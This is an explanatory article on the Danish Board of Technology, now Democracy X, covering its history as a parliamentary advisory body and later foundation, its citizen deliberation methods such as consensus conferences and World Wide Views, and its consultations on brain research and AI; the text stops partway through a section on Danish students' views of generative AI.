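# The Danish Board of Technology: citizen deliberation on technology and artificial intelligence

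## What was the Danish Board of Technology, and what is it now?

The Danish Board of Technology (Teknologirådet) is a Copenhagen organisation that studies how new technologies affect society and involves ordinary citizens in that work. It started in 1986 as a public body advising the Folketing, Denmark's parliament. The Folketing withdrew its grant in 2011 and repealed the law it operated under in 2012. The staff then continued their work in a private, non-profit foundation, which merged with another Danish organisation, DeltagerDanmark, in 2023 and has been called Democracy X since 2024. It is known abroad for methods such as the consensus conference, in which a small panel of lay citizens questions experts and writes a joint report, and World Wide Views, a one-day citizen meeting held in many countries at once. Norway has a separate body also called Teknologirådet.

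### Why Denmark added public debate to expert advice

Technology assessment (TA) is the organised study of a technology's likely effects on society, done to inform public decisions. The Board described its work in an entry in the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, compiled by the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment (EPTA) network of bodies that advise parliaments on technology. It said it studied technology's opportunities and impacts for people, the environment and social conditions. Its aim was to clarify "dilemmas and conflicts", whether or not a recommendation followed.

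The Board organised participatory technology assessments, in which lay citizens or the groups that a technology affects form the judgments, while experts brief them and answer their questions. It seldom offered judgments of its own. Two members of parliament who reviewed the Board's position in 2013 thought this set it apart from Danish think tanks and councils. Their note is the annex to Folketinget's *Beretning om Fonden Teknologirådet* (2014), a committee report on the foundation.

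The founders had an American model in mind, the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave the US Congress expert analysis from 1972 to 1995. Denmark had just been through long disputes over nuclear power, biotechnology and computers in the workplace, including strikes against new machinery. The Danish chapter of *TA Practices in Europe* (Ganzevles and van Est 2012), written by three of the Board's staff and an outside co-author, describes how the political parties then disagreed over the remedy. The Social Democrats and the trade unions wanted a research arm for parliament, to balance the ministries' expertise. The Social Liberals accepted that, but thought assessment also had to inform public debate, in the tradition of *folkeoplysning*, the nineteenth-century popular education movement.

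The concern behind this was that highly specialised technology could give a small group control of important social functions purely because its members understood it, as the sponsors of a 1981 forerunner bill in Folketinget had warned. They proposed an academy that would report to parliament, which would have helped politicians most. The 1985 law went further by requiring the new board both to broaden the knowledge behind parliamentary decisions and to start public debate. Steen Gade, one of the politicians behind the law, later said that "we partly politicized technological choices". A decade on, *Technology Assessment in the Danish Socio-Political Context* (Cronberg, 1996) still described Danish technology assessment as centred on public debate, social experiments and dialogue workshops.

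### Parliament's own board, 1986–1995

Some accounts date the Board from 1985 and others from 1986. Its founding law is Act No. 272 of 6 June 1985, but appointments ran late and the members' first term began on 1 January 1986, according to the notes to Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om et teknologinævn* (1988), a bill to postpone the law's review. The Board's Danish name was then Teknologinævnet, and the English name has been used for both this body and its successor.

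The initiative came from outside the Conservative-Liberal minority government that held office in 1985. The Social Democrats first proposed a council under a ministry, with a chair chosen by the minister, in Folketinget's *Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om teknologivurdering* (1985). The law that passed grew out of a Social Liberal bill and tied the board to parliament instead, through a special committee of nine MPs. The committee chose four of the fifteen board members and recommended one of the four as chair. Research councils, unions, employers, local government, the consumer council, adult education bodies and others named the remaining eleven. Serving politicians could not sit on the board.

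The annual finance act funded the board. The education ministry put the cost of extending the board through 1989 at about DKK 4.6 million, while the Progress Party, a right-wing anti-tax party, put the board's spending for that year at DKK 11.4 million. The party cited its figure in Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om et teknologinævn* (1988), a bill to abolish the board, and complained that the board's reports had no connection with the laws parliament was making. The bill failed, but the founding law remained temporary and parliament kept postponing its review. Meanwhile, the secretariat grew from five people to thirteen.

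### A self-governing institution, 1995–2012

By the mid-1990s most parties praised the board's work but wanted a different structure. When Folketinget (1995) debated a new bill on 19 January that year, Elsebeth Gerner Nielsen of the Social Liberals compared the nine-member committee to an appendix, because it was not attached to any of parliament's standing committees. Henning Urup of the Liberals objected on constitutional grounds that the minister answered for the board but had to appoint the people a parliamentary committee nominated. The research minister, Frank Jensen, proposed a self-governing institution that no minister could instruct.

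Two speakers on the left thought this would make the board less independent. Kjeld Rahbæk Møller of the Socialist People's Party argued that outsiders had trusted the board to be neutral towards the ministries because it belonged to parliament. Bruno Jerup of the Red-Green Alliance feared that the minister's power over appointments would turn it into a ministerial committee. He also wanted to ban it from accepting gifts, since donors might influence its work or people might suspect them of doing so. The Socialist People's Party came to support the bill during the committee stage, as Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om Teknologirådet* (1995) records, while the Progress Party continued to oppose it.

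Act No. 375 of 14 June 1995 took effect on 1 August. Its full text is in the annex to the bill that later repealed it, Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012). The minister now appointed a chair and ten members for three years. The minister chose the chair and three members freely and the other seven from nominations by unions, employers, local government, research councils and similar bodies. A second assembly of up to fifty representatives met twice a year to debate ideas. Only the governing board could set the work programme, though parliament and government could suggest topics. In return for its grant, the Board had to give parliament advice and an annual report.

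The act also let the Board choose how it assessed a technology, but emphasized methods that directly involved members of the public. The minister told the committee that a third of the budget should go to public education, and the government had set aside DKK 10 million for the Board.

In 2001 a new Liberal-led government listed the Board for closure. The Board survived, but with a substantial budget cut. By 2011 its grant was DKK 10.5 million, close to the sum set aside in 1995. The Board grew by selling its services to municipalities, regions, government agencies and EU institutions, and its total turnover reached just over DKK 20 million. About half its income therefore already came from outside clients before it lost its state grant. The Board also reported to EPTA that requests for parliamentary hearings had fallen markedly over about five years, which it attributed to Danish politics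 hardening into left and right blocs with little interest in common ground.

### Abolition

The Board ended as a by-product of a deal on research funding. On 15 November 2011 the government and every other party in the Folketing agreed to raise the research reserve for 2012 by DKK 300 million, to 986 million, and to fund this partly by ending the Board's grant. That saved about DKK 10 million a year, a thirtieth of the increase. Politicians from the three governing parties, the Social Democrats, the Social Liberals and the Socialist People's Party, had created the Board in 1985.

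Money was the main reason the government gave for closing the Board. In *Skriftlig fremsættelse* (2012), the minister, Østergaard, also wanted to open up the field the Board had occupied, but did not explain who might fill it. Nobody had evaluated the Board beforehand, and many critics objected to this. The Swedish science-and-society organisation Vetenskap & Allmänhet was among the early objectors, in *Danish Board of Technology threatened with closure* (2011). The public consultation on the bill drew 111 replies, of which one supported closure and 100 argued against it or asked that someone continue the work. Universities, unions, industry associations and the Lord Mayor of Copenhagen were among the critics, as Ganzevles and van Est report, and *Nature* and *Science* both ran critical pieces. Around half of those 100 replies came from abroad. They are good evidence of the Board's standing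 among people who knew its work, but much weaker evidence that Danish voters would have missed it.

The Board became a foundation in 2012, although it is commonly described as "a foundation since 2011". The 2011 agreement ended its funding, but the institution existed until parliament repealed its act. Østergaard introduced the bill on 1 February 2012. The law, Folketinget's *Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), is dated 18 June, appeared in the official gazette on 19 June and took effect the next day. The Board had offered the minister a choice between a new budget from 2013 and a private foundation. He chose the foundation, which was established that spring and took over the staff and activities on 20 June 2012.

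### A private foundation that still wanted a parliament

In Danish law the new body was an *erhvervsdrivende fond*, a foundation that may run a business but must spend any surplus on its charitable purposes. Its constitution kept the old statutory tasks and added a general permission to do paid research, analysis and dialogue. Its governing board had six to eight members, none appointed by a minister. After a transitional period, the assembly of representatives was to elect two members and the employees two more. The outgoing board would fill most of the remaining seats, one after consulting EPTA, and the Folketing could name one member. Politicians could no longer abolish the organisation, but they had no obligation to fund it. The state gave about €1 million to cover the cost of the change and the deficits expected in 2012 and 2013.

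Turnover roughly halved to DKK 9.5 million, below the about 12 million the foundation needed to break even. The foundation kept most of its staff and had 16 permanent employees by the time of the 2014 committee report.

For its first two years, the foundation had a provisional arrangement with parliament's research committee, dating from September 2012. Two MPs, Jens Henrik Thulesen Dahl of the Danish People's Party and Per Clausen of the Red-Green Alliance, joined its assembly of representatives. Any parliamentary committee that wanted a study from the foundation could ask the Folketing to pay for it. In their note in the Folketinget report, the two MPs concluded that this had not worked. Committees had no fund to apply to, their own budgets were too small, and parliament had no procedure for commissioning a project. The foundation had sounded out a committee chair and several members early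 on, seen that the arrangement would not bring in work, and looked elsewhere for work to survive.

Thulesen Dahl and Clausen weighed four replacements. They rejected a direct service contract because parliament would be taking ongoing advice from a private foundation, and they had doubts about a German-style tender because only one bidder could realistically win it. One-off grants in the finance act would not give continuity. They preferred an agreement between parliament, government and foundation, revised annually so that it always covered the next three years, with paid contracts from several ministries. The committee offered much less in its response on 1 April 2014, which passed on their note, asked for Denmark's place in EPTA to continue and welcomed possible cooperation, but stated that the government need not take part.

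This most visibly affected the foundation's membership of EPTA, which requires full members to have a working relation with their parliament and a funded programme of technology assessment. The network let the foundation remain a full member for 2013 and 2014 while the Danes settled their arrangements, and the two MPs warned that it could not go on representing Denmark without meeting both conditions. EPTA's country page, *Denmark*, lists the foundation as an associate member since 2017. This is most likely because the relationship the MPs had asked for was never funded.

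### What commissioned work changed

PACITA (Parliaments and Civil Society in Technology Assessment) illustrates the foundation's new position. The EU's research programme funded this four-year project, which began on 1 April 2011 with the Board coordinating fifteen partners. It grew out of a 2008 meeting of European parliaments' science committees, which had resolved to work for a technology assessment body in every European country. The partners compared existing institutions and helped countries without one work out what they needed. Seven months after the project began, the Danish parliament decided to close the Board, which therefore spent most of the project advising other countries on how to set up the kind of body Denmark had given up.

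PACITA was useful and kept experienced people employed, but it did not answer a question from a Danish politician. The foundation admitted to the two MPs that its projects now came from EU research calls and the priorities of charitable funds, and so were not focused enough on what political decision-makers could use. After a thorough search, it had found only one or two Danish charitable funds whose aims matched its own. Under the 1995 act, the Board had drawn up a work plan each autumn after inviting suggestions from anyone, but now a topic also needed a paying client.

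To address concerns about its independence, the foundation set rules to keep funders from influencing the projects they paid for, with separate companies for some lines of business if necessary. Such rules can protect a project's findings, but they don't affect which projects find a sponsor. Jerup had warned in 1995 that gifts could steer the Board even if nobody intended it, and by 2014 the foundation acknowledged that its funders' priorities were shaping its choice of subjects.

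The model worked financially. Before the change of name, the Danish Board of Technology's *About us* page listed more than thirty staff and linked most of the Board's European activity to EU research programmes. One of these was the Human Brain Project, a ten-year brain research programme. The European Commission also hired the Board to help run its citizens' panels.

### The merger and the new name

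DeltagerDanmark ("ParticipationDenmark") was a younger organisation that worked with Danish municipalities on climate and local participation. The Danish Board of Technology's *Merger of organisations* announced that the two would complete their merger in the first quarter of 2023, with a combined 65 employees and revenue of 5.3 million. The announcement doesn't give the currency, but euros are far more plausible than kroner for an organisation with 65 employees. DeltagerDanmark's co-founder, the sociologist Rune Baastrup, became director, and the Board's acting director, Bjørn Bedsted, became his deputy.

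The Board legally survived the transaction with DeltagerDanmark, which EPTA describes as a purchase. The plan was for DeltagerDanmark's staff and assets to move into the existing foundation, which kept its non-profit form. Democracy X, as the foundation has been called since 2024, is therefore the same legal entity that was established in 2012. Its remit has widened. The EPTA page lists three challenges it works on: technological acceleration, the strain on planetary boundaries and the renewal of democracy. Its projects often involve Danish MPs, though the duty to report to them ended when the 1995 act ceased to apply.

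## How do its methods for citizen deliberation work?

The Board has run scenario workshops, role plays and local hearings, but its best-known formats leave the conclusions to lay citizens. In some, the citizens write a joint text, and in others they vote on questions prepared by the organisers. The organisers usually decide the subject. For example, the Board's governors picked six projects for 2002 from 172 suggestions, according to Heierbacher's *The Danish Board of Technology*, a case study that draws on an interview with one of the Board's project managers.

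### The consensus conference

In a consensus conference, 12 to 16 lay people judge a disputed technology. The organisers first look for volunteers. Times Higher Education's *Creating the citizen scientist*, which discusses British, Danish and Dutch experience, lists open advertisement for non-experts as one of the agreed essentials of the format. The organisers try to match the panel to the population by demographics, but not by political opinion.

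The panel spends two weekends studying the subject and drawing up the questions it wants answered. These questions set the agenda for the conference, which lasts four days and is open to the public. Experts answer the panel, and interest groups and policymakers also appear as witnesses. The panel then withdraws to write its report, which it presents to politicians and the press. Members discuss the text until they reach a shared position, rather than bargaining or taking a majority vote, according to *The Danish consensus conference*, a critical evaluation of the model. For the 1993 conference on infertility, a panel of 13 met at the Danish parliament from 29 October to 1 November, according to Participedia, an online database of participation projects.

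The format's main strength is that lay people decide which questions the experts must answer. If a doctor presents a new fertility treatment as a matter of safety, the panel can insist on discussing who should pay for it, or whether anyone should offer it. But the panel does not choose its subject. *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France* compares a Swiss conference on electricity and society in May 1998 with a French one on genetically modified crops and food a month later. It finds that how democratic such a conference is depends heavily on how the organisers initially frame the issue. A panel on electricity and society can ask how much power people ought to use, while a panel on modified crops starts from a product that companies already want to sell.

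Critics also question the demand for consensus. Horst and Irwin (2010), in *Nations at Ease with Radical Knowledge*, quote the sociologists Ulrike Felt and Brian Wynne, who asked why agreement should be better input for policy than an account of where people disagree. Horst and Irwin argue that citizens might agree about genetically modified food if everyone saw it as a question of how much risk is acceptable, but people dispute what the problem is as well as the answer. A joint text can hide these disputes because its readers cannot tell whether all 13 people agreed wholeheartedly or some gave way on the last evening.

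Thirteen volunteers cannot statistically represent a population. The case for listening to them therefore has to rest on the reasons in their report, which politicians can read and judge.

In *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (1998), Simon Joss surveyed Danish MPs by post, interviewed some of them in depth and used a representative poll to find out whether the public knew of consensus conferences. He concluded that participation should be understood as a "facilitating mechanism", not a substitute for established decision-making.

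Heierbacher gives figures from a European study of the same question, probably Joss's, without naming its author. Three-quarters of MPs knew of consensus conferences, and about half of those had attended one. Only 13% of those who knew of them, or about one in ten of all MPs, thought they sometimes led to parliamentary debates, laws or other initiatives.

One exception was a panel that took a firm stand against employers requiring blood tests from job applicants. Parliament banned the practice in 1992, partly because of the conference, according to Heierbacher. More often, reports reached parliament years before it took up an issue or a few months after it had decided.

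Horst and Irwin argue against judging such exercises by their policy effects alone, and starting public debate was one of the Board's statutory tasks. But a poll of who has heard of the conferences is a weak measure of debate. Dryzek and Tucker, in *Deliberative innovation to different effect*, compared conferences on genetically modified food in Denmark, France and the United States. They found that the potential of citizen panels differs greatly between political systems, and they class Denmark as "actively inclusive". If only one MP in ten saw effects there, a country with a less receptive system that copies the format should not expect more.

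### World Wide Views

The Board developed World Wide Views for UN negotiations, in which ordinary citizens have practically no part. It wanted a method that poor countries could afford and results that negotiators could compare between countries. So it cut the process to a single day and replaced the joint report with votes.

The Danish Board of Technology Foundation's *World Wide Views on Climate and Energy* (2015) describes how the 2015 round worked. Each site aimed for about 100 citizens, who had all received the same 32-page booklet in their own language. They sat at tables of five to eight people with a trained facilitator and went through five themed sessions. Each session began with a short video repeating the booklet's main points, followed by discussion at the tables and a vote. Across the five sessions, citizens voted individually and anonymously on the same 34 multiple-choice questions.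 Staff counted the votes and immediately posted the results on a website where anyone could compare countries.

The first round, on global warming, took place on 26 September 2009, before the UN climate summit in Copenhagen. The organisers' policy report, *World Wide Views on Global Warming*, gives a total of roughly 4,000 citizens in 38 countries. Their press release, *A Clear Message from World Citizens to COP15* (2009), gives 4,400. That is probably the planned number, since the Swiss Academy of Sciences (SCNAT) lists 44 meetings of 100 people in *Results of the World Wide Views on Global Warming*. About nine in ten participants thought a deal at the summit was urgent.

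A round on biodiversity followed in 2012, held with the secretariat of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity ahead of that year's biodiversity summit in India. The round on climate and energy, on 6 June 2015, had 97 meetings in 76 countries, and the organisers called it the largest global citizen consultation ever. They put the total at 10,000 citizens, but their own average of 89 people per meeting gives about 8,600.

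**One question from briefing to vote**

The journalist Gerard Wynn wrote *Information booklet* (Wynn, Bedsted and colleagues, 2015) with three of the Board's staff. Its chapter on tools to tackle climate change has one page on the question "Should the world stop exploring for fossil fuels?", with a chart of the carbon dioxide that each fuel's proven reserves could release. Seven advisers reviewed the booklet for accuracy and balance. Most were climate researchers, but they also included a communications coordinator from the campaign group Climate Action Network and the head of the French gas association's environment commission. The organisers tested the material on focus groups in Japan, the United States, France and Uganda.

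On the day, after the video and the table discussion, citizens answered the question "How should the world deal with exploration for new fossil fuel reserves?" These were the results for the world and for seven of the large fossil fuel producers:

| | Stop all exploration | Stop only for coal | Continue exploring | Don't know or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 45% | 17% | 23% | 15% |
| Canada | 72% | 8% | 10% | 10% |
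| United States | 59% | 7% | 23% | 11% |
| Germany | 51% | 15% | 18% | 15% |
| Kuwait | 48% | 0% | 35% | 17% |
| China | 27% | 26% | 11% | 35% |
| Iran | 20% | 13% | 40% | 27% |
| Russia | 19% | 16% | 41% | 24% |

The organisers added the first two columns and reported that 62% wanted to stop exploring for coal, which is fair. They also counted China among the countries where the largest group favoured stopping all exploration, although the largest group of Chinese participants, 35%, did not know or did not wish to answer.

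Worldwide, 15% of participants answered "don't know" to this question, more than for any other, and the organisers acknowledged that the issue needed more consideration. The vote did not show what these people were unsure about, which a consensus conference could have explored.

Votes are also easy to report in opposite ways. The day after the meetings, *Global citizens 'very concerned' about climate* (2015) reported that fewer than half of the participants supported a carbon tax. Shankleman, in *90 per cent of world supports carbon tax to tackle climate change*, reported near-unanimous support in the same consultation. Most likely, the ballot offered several kinds of tax and the higher figure adds them together. Citizens writing a text together would have had to specify which tax they wanted, and probably why.

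World Wide Views on Global Warming's *Questions and Information Material* explains that the questions had to be identical so that countries could be compared, and fixed so that policymakers would understand the results. The organisers knew that this had a drawback, so in 2009 they also gave citizens time to write and vote on their own recommendations. In 2015 they let the national partners decide whether to do this, and only some did.

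**Who set the agenda**

The organisers chose the 2015 questions for their relevance to the UN talks, with advice from national partners, industry groups, civil society and climate experts. This made the answers useful to negotiators but gave citizens little chance to object that the talks were about the wrong things.

Funding also affected who could take part. In 2009 most partners covered their own costs, and World Wide Views on Global Warming notes that several willing partners could not join for lack of funds. In 2015 France was due to host the December climate summit in Paris. Its environment ministry supported meetings in 61 countries, and its embassies helped to find local organisers. Participants everywhere watched welcome messages from the French environment minister and the head of the UN climate secretariat before they voted on what the summit should agree. Both speakers represented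 institutions that wanted a deal, though none of this proves that the answers were biased.

**Whether 100 people can speak for a country**

The organisers asked each partner to recruit participants who matched the local population in age, gender, occupation, education and urban or rural residence, and to exclude climate experts and interested parties. Partners also used figures on membership of environmental groups, where these existed, to avoid recruiting too many activists. Some partners recruited from only part of their country or region to save money.

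Even a random sample of 89 people has a margin of error of about plus or minus ten percentage points. The German meeting had just over 70 randomly selected participants, according to *Citizen Consultation "World Wide Views on Climate and Energy"* (2017), a report from Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt. With a sample of that size, 51% support for stopping all exploration could correspond to anywhere from about 39% to 62% of Germans. Kuwait's percentages fit a vote of only 23 people, or a multiple of that. If 23 people voted, the 48% reported for Kuwait represents 11 of them.

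Counting every participant equally in the world figures gives Europeans far too much weight, because Europe held 26 of the 97 meetings while Asia and Oceania, where well over half of humanity lives, held 21. The share of participants who were "very concerned" about climate change rose from 62% in 2009 to 78% in 2015. The organisers concluded that concern had grown, but the 2015 round covered twice as many countries, so the rise may partly reflect who took part.

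The organisers reply that World Wide Views, unlike an opinion poll, is meant to find out what people think after receiving balanced information and discussing it for a day. They also consider the sample large and diverse enough to show general trends clearly. This is a reasonable defence of lopsided results, such as the nine in ten who found a climate deal urgent in 2009. But two meetings of this size cannot reliably show a difference of less than about 15 points between countries, which is a serious limitation because comparison was a main reason for using votes.

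Some of the scholars who know the method best have also worked on it. Richard Worthington, for example, edited a 2012 academic volume about World Wide Views with Mikko Rask and Minna Lammi, and the 2015 results report lists him among the experts and partners who gave special support.

### CIVISTI

Citizens had more control over the starting point in CIVISTI, an EU-funded project on future research priorities. People in seven countries wrote visions of the future they wanted. Experts turned these into research recommendations, which citizens then ranked.

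Citizens supplied the subject matter in this method, and the risk lay in the middle step, when their ideas were turned into proposals. A wish to grow old among one's neighbours might become a proposal for research on household sensors. Citizens can reject a proposal that misrepresents their idea by ranking it low, but they can't correct it through the ranking.

### The citizens' panel on animal welfare

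In 2025–26, Democracy X again had a small group write a joint text, but chose its members more carefully than before. In 2024, nine Danish parties had signed an agreement on animal welfare, *Sammen om dyrene* ("Together for the Animals"), which called for a citizens' panel. Democracy X ran the panel with the organisation We Do Democracy, independently of the ministry. Its 36 members met over two weekends and three online evenings, according to EPTA's *Citizen's panel on animal welfare*.

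The organisers chose participants by stratified random selection. In October 2025, 10,012 adults received an invitation by digital post, and 491 volunteered. The organisers then drew 36 of the volunteers by lottery so that the group matched the population on age, gender and place of residence, according to *36 daneses al azar podrían decidir el futuro del sector porcino* (2026), an article on the Spanish farming site Agrodigital.

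Sending invitations is fairer than advertising, because it reaches people who were not looking to take part. But only 5% of those invited signed up, and a lottery among them cannot correct for traits that the organisers don't measure. Agrodigital lists three traits, which do not include education or views on meat or farming. People who already cared about pigs were probably more willing to give up two unpaid weekends.

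The members worked for about 32 hours between January and April 2026. They heard from researchers, animal welfare organisations and pig farmers, then drafted eight recommendations with 33 measures. According to *Fewer pigs, more space*, an article by Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for more citizen participation, the panel wanted far fewer pigs. It also wanted each pig to have at least 1.3 square metres indoors and 2.4 outdoors, immediately in new barns and by 2040 in existing ones. It called for stricter inspections, harsher punishments and an end to routine tail docking. It also wanted to stop exports of live pigs, within five years according to *Borgerpanel vil skære i griseproduktionen og stoppe eksporten inden fem år* (Bønløkke, 2026). The panel thought a 95% cut in conventional pig farming appropriate if that kind of farming did not change. Denmark had 12.3 million pigs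 at the start of 2026, and the industry puts its 2025 exports at DKK 36.9 billion.

Members could also vote on the measures and publish a minority opinion, which addresses one objection to the consensus conference. The measures won 97% approval on average, and nobody published a minority opinion. The evidence may have persuaded people, or few sceptics may have signed up. Three researchers on animal ethics and welfare who accompanied the panel judged its information balanced, but the organisers recommended a broader range of information next time. They also recommended more time, payment for participants and more money to follow up the results. Only 31 of the 36 members had taken part regularly.

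The panel handed over its recommendations on 2 September 2026. The minister for nature and animal welfare, Christian Rabjerg Madsen, promised to take them seriously and include them in the work of a planned four-party group on the future of pig farming. Lars Aagaard, who chairs parliament's environment and food committee, praised the panel but found some proposals "pretty radical and categorical" and said an assessment of their economic cost was missing. The chair of the pig producers' association, Jeppe Bloch Nielsen, rejected an export ban, saying it would break EU rules on the free movement of goods. Bjørn Bedsted of Democracy X responded to the general criticism that the proposals were wishful thinking by saying the members had considered the consequences. They may have, but politicians who have to defend a 95% cut will still want an estimate of the economic cost.

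Later that month the government announced measures that resembled what the panel had asked for. *Danmark inför "svinestop"* (Sandin, 2026) reported on 24 September that the government had moved to ban new or expanded conventional pig farms. Five days later the government presented a new inspection agency, 50% more inspections and a maximum sentence of six years, up from two, for the worst offences.

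B.T.'s *Regeringen præsenterer ny styrelse* (2026) links the inspection package to severe criticism from the national audit office in April. The new government had also announced major changes to pig farming by 2 June (Krøll, 2026, *Griseproducent raser mod regeringsgrundlaget*), three months before the handover. The panel should therefore not be credited with these steps. Its members are due to hear within six months what has happened to their proposals, and a further review is to follow after two years. The government is not obliged to carry out any of the proposals.

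## What has it asked citizens about AI, and what did they answer?

Much of the Board's work with citizens on artificial intelligence came out of the EU's Human Brain Project. Through it, the Board consulted Europeans on military and political uses of brain research in 2017–18 and on AI in 2019. Under its new name, Democracy X, it has since asked Danish students about generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request, and in 2026 its topic was an AI assistant for Danish public services. The Europeans consulted in 2017–18 and the Danish students both saw benefits in the technology they were asked about and wanted clearer rules for it.

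### Brain research and its military uses

The Human Brain Project began in 2013 and combined neuroscience with computing, partly in the hope that knowledge of the brain would advance AI. The Board belonged to its ethics and society group from the start. Lars Klüver, the Board's director, led the project's public engagement, and in 2020 his colleague Lise Bitsch became joint leader of its work on responsible research. She later edited an anthology about that work, *Ethics and Society in Brain Research* (Bitsch, 2023). In the preface, two leaders of the ethics and society group, the neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux and the philosopher Kathinka Evers, write that other large brain projects treated ethics as a matter of regulation, whereas this one also funded it as research. Working within the project gave the Board unusually good access to the scientists, but also made it a partner in the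 project it was asking citizens to judge.

The project had committed itself to civilian research, but its results could still be useful to armies, intelligence services, police forces and political organisations, a problem known as dual use. *Citizens consulted on how to deal with possible dual use* describes how the Danish Board of Technology consulted 2,289 people about this problem. Of these, 2,048 answered an online survey between September and December 2017, after texts and a video had explained the research and its dilemmas. The other 241 attended full-day workshops in eight countries in November 2017 and March 2018, with about 30 people per country. They received material beforehand, and trained facilitators helped with the discussion. The Board counts 12 countries in all, but its lists name only 11.

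Both groups considered questions of principle and three examples of how others might apply the research. Workshop participants also wrote recommendations and said who should carry them out.

Participants widely supported research in neuroscience, neurotechnology and brain-inspired computing. Their most common concerns were surveillance, privacy and hacking, artificial intelligence, and social and political control and manipulation. They wanted international regulation, ethical guidelines and a permanent body to monitor and enforce them. They also asked for a wider debate about which research should receive public money and whose interests it should serve, and for more public involvement in setting the research agenda.

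The Board's summary gives no percentages, so "widespread support" could mean 60% or 95%. The online respondents were probably more interested in science than most Europeans, because the Board promoted the survey publicly and people chose whether to take it. The recommendations are more useful than the measure of support, but two of them conflict. Participants wanted researchers to be open about their results but worried about how security services might use them, and publishing a method makes it available to everyone, including those services.

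The Board advised the project's scientists to take the concerns seriously, partly because future funding depended on public acceptance. It wrote that backing regulation and guidelines could be a form of "self-preservation", since unaddressed concerns might grow into opposition. Scientists may well have found this persuasive, but they could follow the advice by reassuring the public without changing any of their research.

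The ethics group later published an opinion on responsible dual use, and the project set up a working group on the subject. It is hard to tell how much the citizens influenced either, because the Board had also consulted experts and interest groups on the same questions.

### AI 360 and EuropeSay

The Board began its consultation on AI with a workshop called AI 360, held in Copenhagen on 21 and 22 March 2019 for specialists in law, ethics, social science, culture, politics and economics. In its announcement, *AI 360 l Copenhagen* (2019), the Board promised a discussion aimed at action and free of "lofty visions of far-fetched futures". The workshop's report went to the European Commission and the Human Brain Project, and became the basis for a citizen consultation that autumn.

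The Danish Board of Technology's *AI 360*, a summary of the workshop, lists the experts' proposals. The experts suggested an AI ombudsperson, a quality mark for trustworthy companies and online anonymity by default. Public authorities would approve algorithms case by case, much as they approve chemicals and gene technology, and developers would have to test routinely for bias and publish the results in their annual reports. The experts also proposed taxing companies on their turnover in the EU and giving every citizen tokens to exchange for retraining.

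They also raised "red flags", problems that would remain even if politicians adopted all of this. They saw no good way to prevent AI's benefits and risks from being distributed unequally, in either the short or long term. For the short term, which they set at 2025, they also saw no adequate solution for social cohesion and inclusion.

This order reversed that of the consensus conference, where the lay panel's questions come first. Starting with experts let the Board give citizens a well-informed set of issues, but citizens had less chance to raise issues the experts had missed.

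The citizen consultation EuropeSay on AI took place in small meetings that needed no hall or professional facilitators. According to the Danish Board of Technology's *EuropeSay* (2019), a volunteer host invited four to eight people, such as friends, relatives, colleagues or members of the same sports club, to a living room or anywhere else with internet access. An online platform guided them through about two and a half hours of short texts, videos and discussion, with questions to answer at the end of each round. The host took part on equal terms with the guests and had no special duties once the meeting had started.

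The Board planned for more than 700 citizens in 14 EU countries, about 50 per country. At five to nine people per meeting, that would have taken roughly 80 to 140 meetings. These figures were targets announced in advance, so they do not show how many people took part. One of the Board's project managers discussed preliminary results on Danish radio on 18 February 2020. The Board's *Human Brain Project* page lists the final report, *Insight into Europeans' informed and considered views on Artificial Intelligence*, but does not summarise the answers.

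**What inviting friends does to a sample**

The Board hoped to learn "what the European population actually thinks", but recruiting participants through hosts makes that very difficult. People who volunteer to host an evening about AI are probably more interested in it than most, and their guests are likely to resemble them in age, education and outlook.

The likeness within each group also makes the sample less informative than its size suggests. Statisticians estimate the loss with a simple formula:

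effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of participants, m is the size of each group, and ρ measures how similar answers are within a group, from 0 (no more alike than strangers' answers) to 1 (identical). If 700 people met in groups of seven and ρ was 0.2, a figure chosen only for illustration, their answers would provide as much information as those of about 320 people chosen independently. The answers of the 50 participants in one country would provide as much as those of about 23. The formula cannot correct for bias in who volunteered, and more meetings of the same kind would not remove that bias.

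The format was cheap, and it could reach people who would never attend a public meeting but would accept a friend's invitation. Some people also speak more freely among friends, although others avoid arguing with people they will see again. There was no facilitator to bring in quiet guests. EuropeSay was therefore better suited to starting conversations and collecting reasons than to measuring European opinion.

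In February 2024, the foundation TrygFonden and Denmark's digitalisation ministry held a deliberative poll on AI, a method that surveys people before and after they receive information and discuss it. The Board was not an organiser. TrygFonden's *Afrapportering på folkehøring* (2024) reports that more than 25,000 randomly chosen Danes received the first questionnaire and that 356 came to the meeting. Afterwards, 88% called themselves supporters of AI, 20 percentage points more than at recruitment. Participants also became more worried about digital fraud and misinformation.

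Without the first survey, the final 88% would not have shown that participants had become more positive. The surveys don't show why they did. They may have understood AI better, or they may have been influenced by a weekend with the organisers' material and demonstrations. The lottery also didn't produce a fully representative group. People in their sixties made up 24% of participants but 14% of adult Danes, and people from the capital region made up 19% instead of a representative 32%. The organisers acknowledged that too few people from ethnic minorities had come.

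EuropeSay is now mainly of historical interest. In 2019, the Board told citizens that they already encountered AI in targeted news, suggested routes and purchases, public administration and medical diagnosis. ChatGPT appeared three years later, so participants were not judging systems that could write school essays.

The Board also helped write the Human Brain Project's *Opinion on Trust and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, which the ethics group published in 2021 with three universities. The opinion makes six recommendations on what the project could learn from the wider discussion of AI. The published summary refers to policies from the EU and other bodies, but not to EuropeSay.

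### Danish students on generative AI

In 2024, Democracy X consulted students about generative AI, together with the Danish Data Ethics Council and TrygFonden. *Den Nationale Ungedialog om Generativ AI* (Holm, Neuhaus and Bitsch, 2025) reports on 361 participants from six schools and colleges, with an average age of 18.6. The students used a digital platform meant to teach them about the technology and collect their views. The organisers chose learning, deepfakes (realistic fake videos) and personal relationships as themes, and essays were among the main subjects.

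In their answers about school, 52% described generative AI as helpful. They used it to summarise long texts, explain difficult words and suggest ideas, often without having learned how to use it well. About 45% described their schooling as pressured and used AI to meet deadlines. Many also thought AI could harm their learning, and one wrote that too much of it made the brain "far too lazy, very lazy". Several complained that their teachers banned AI or could not discuss it with them, so they used it at home without guidance.

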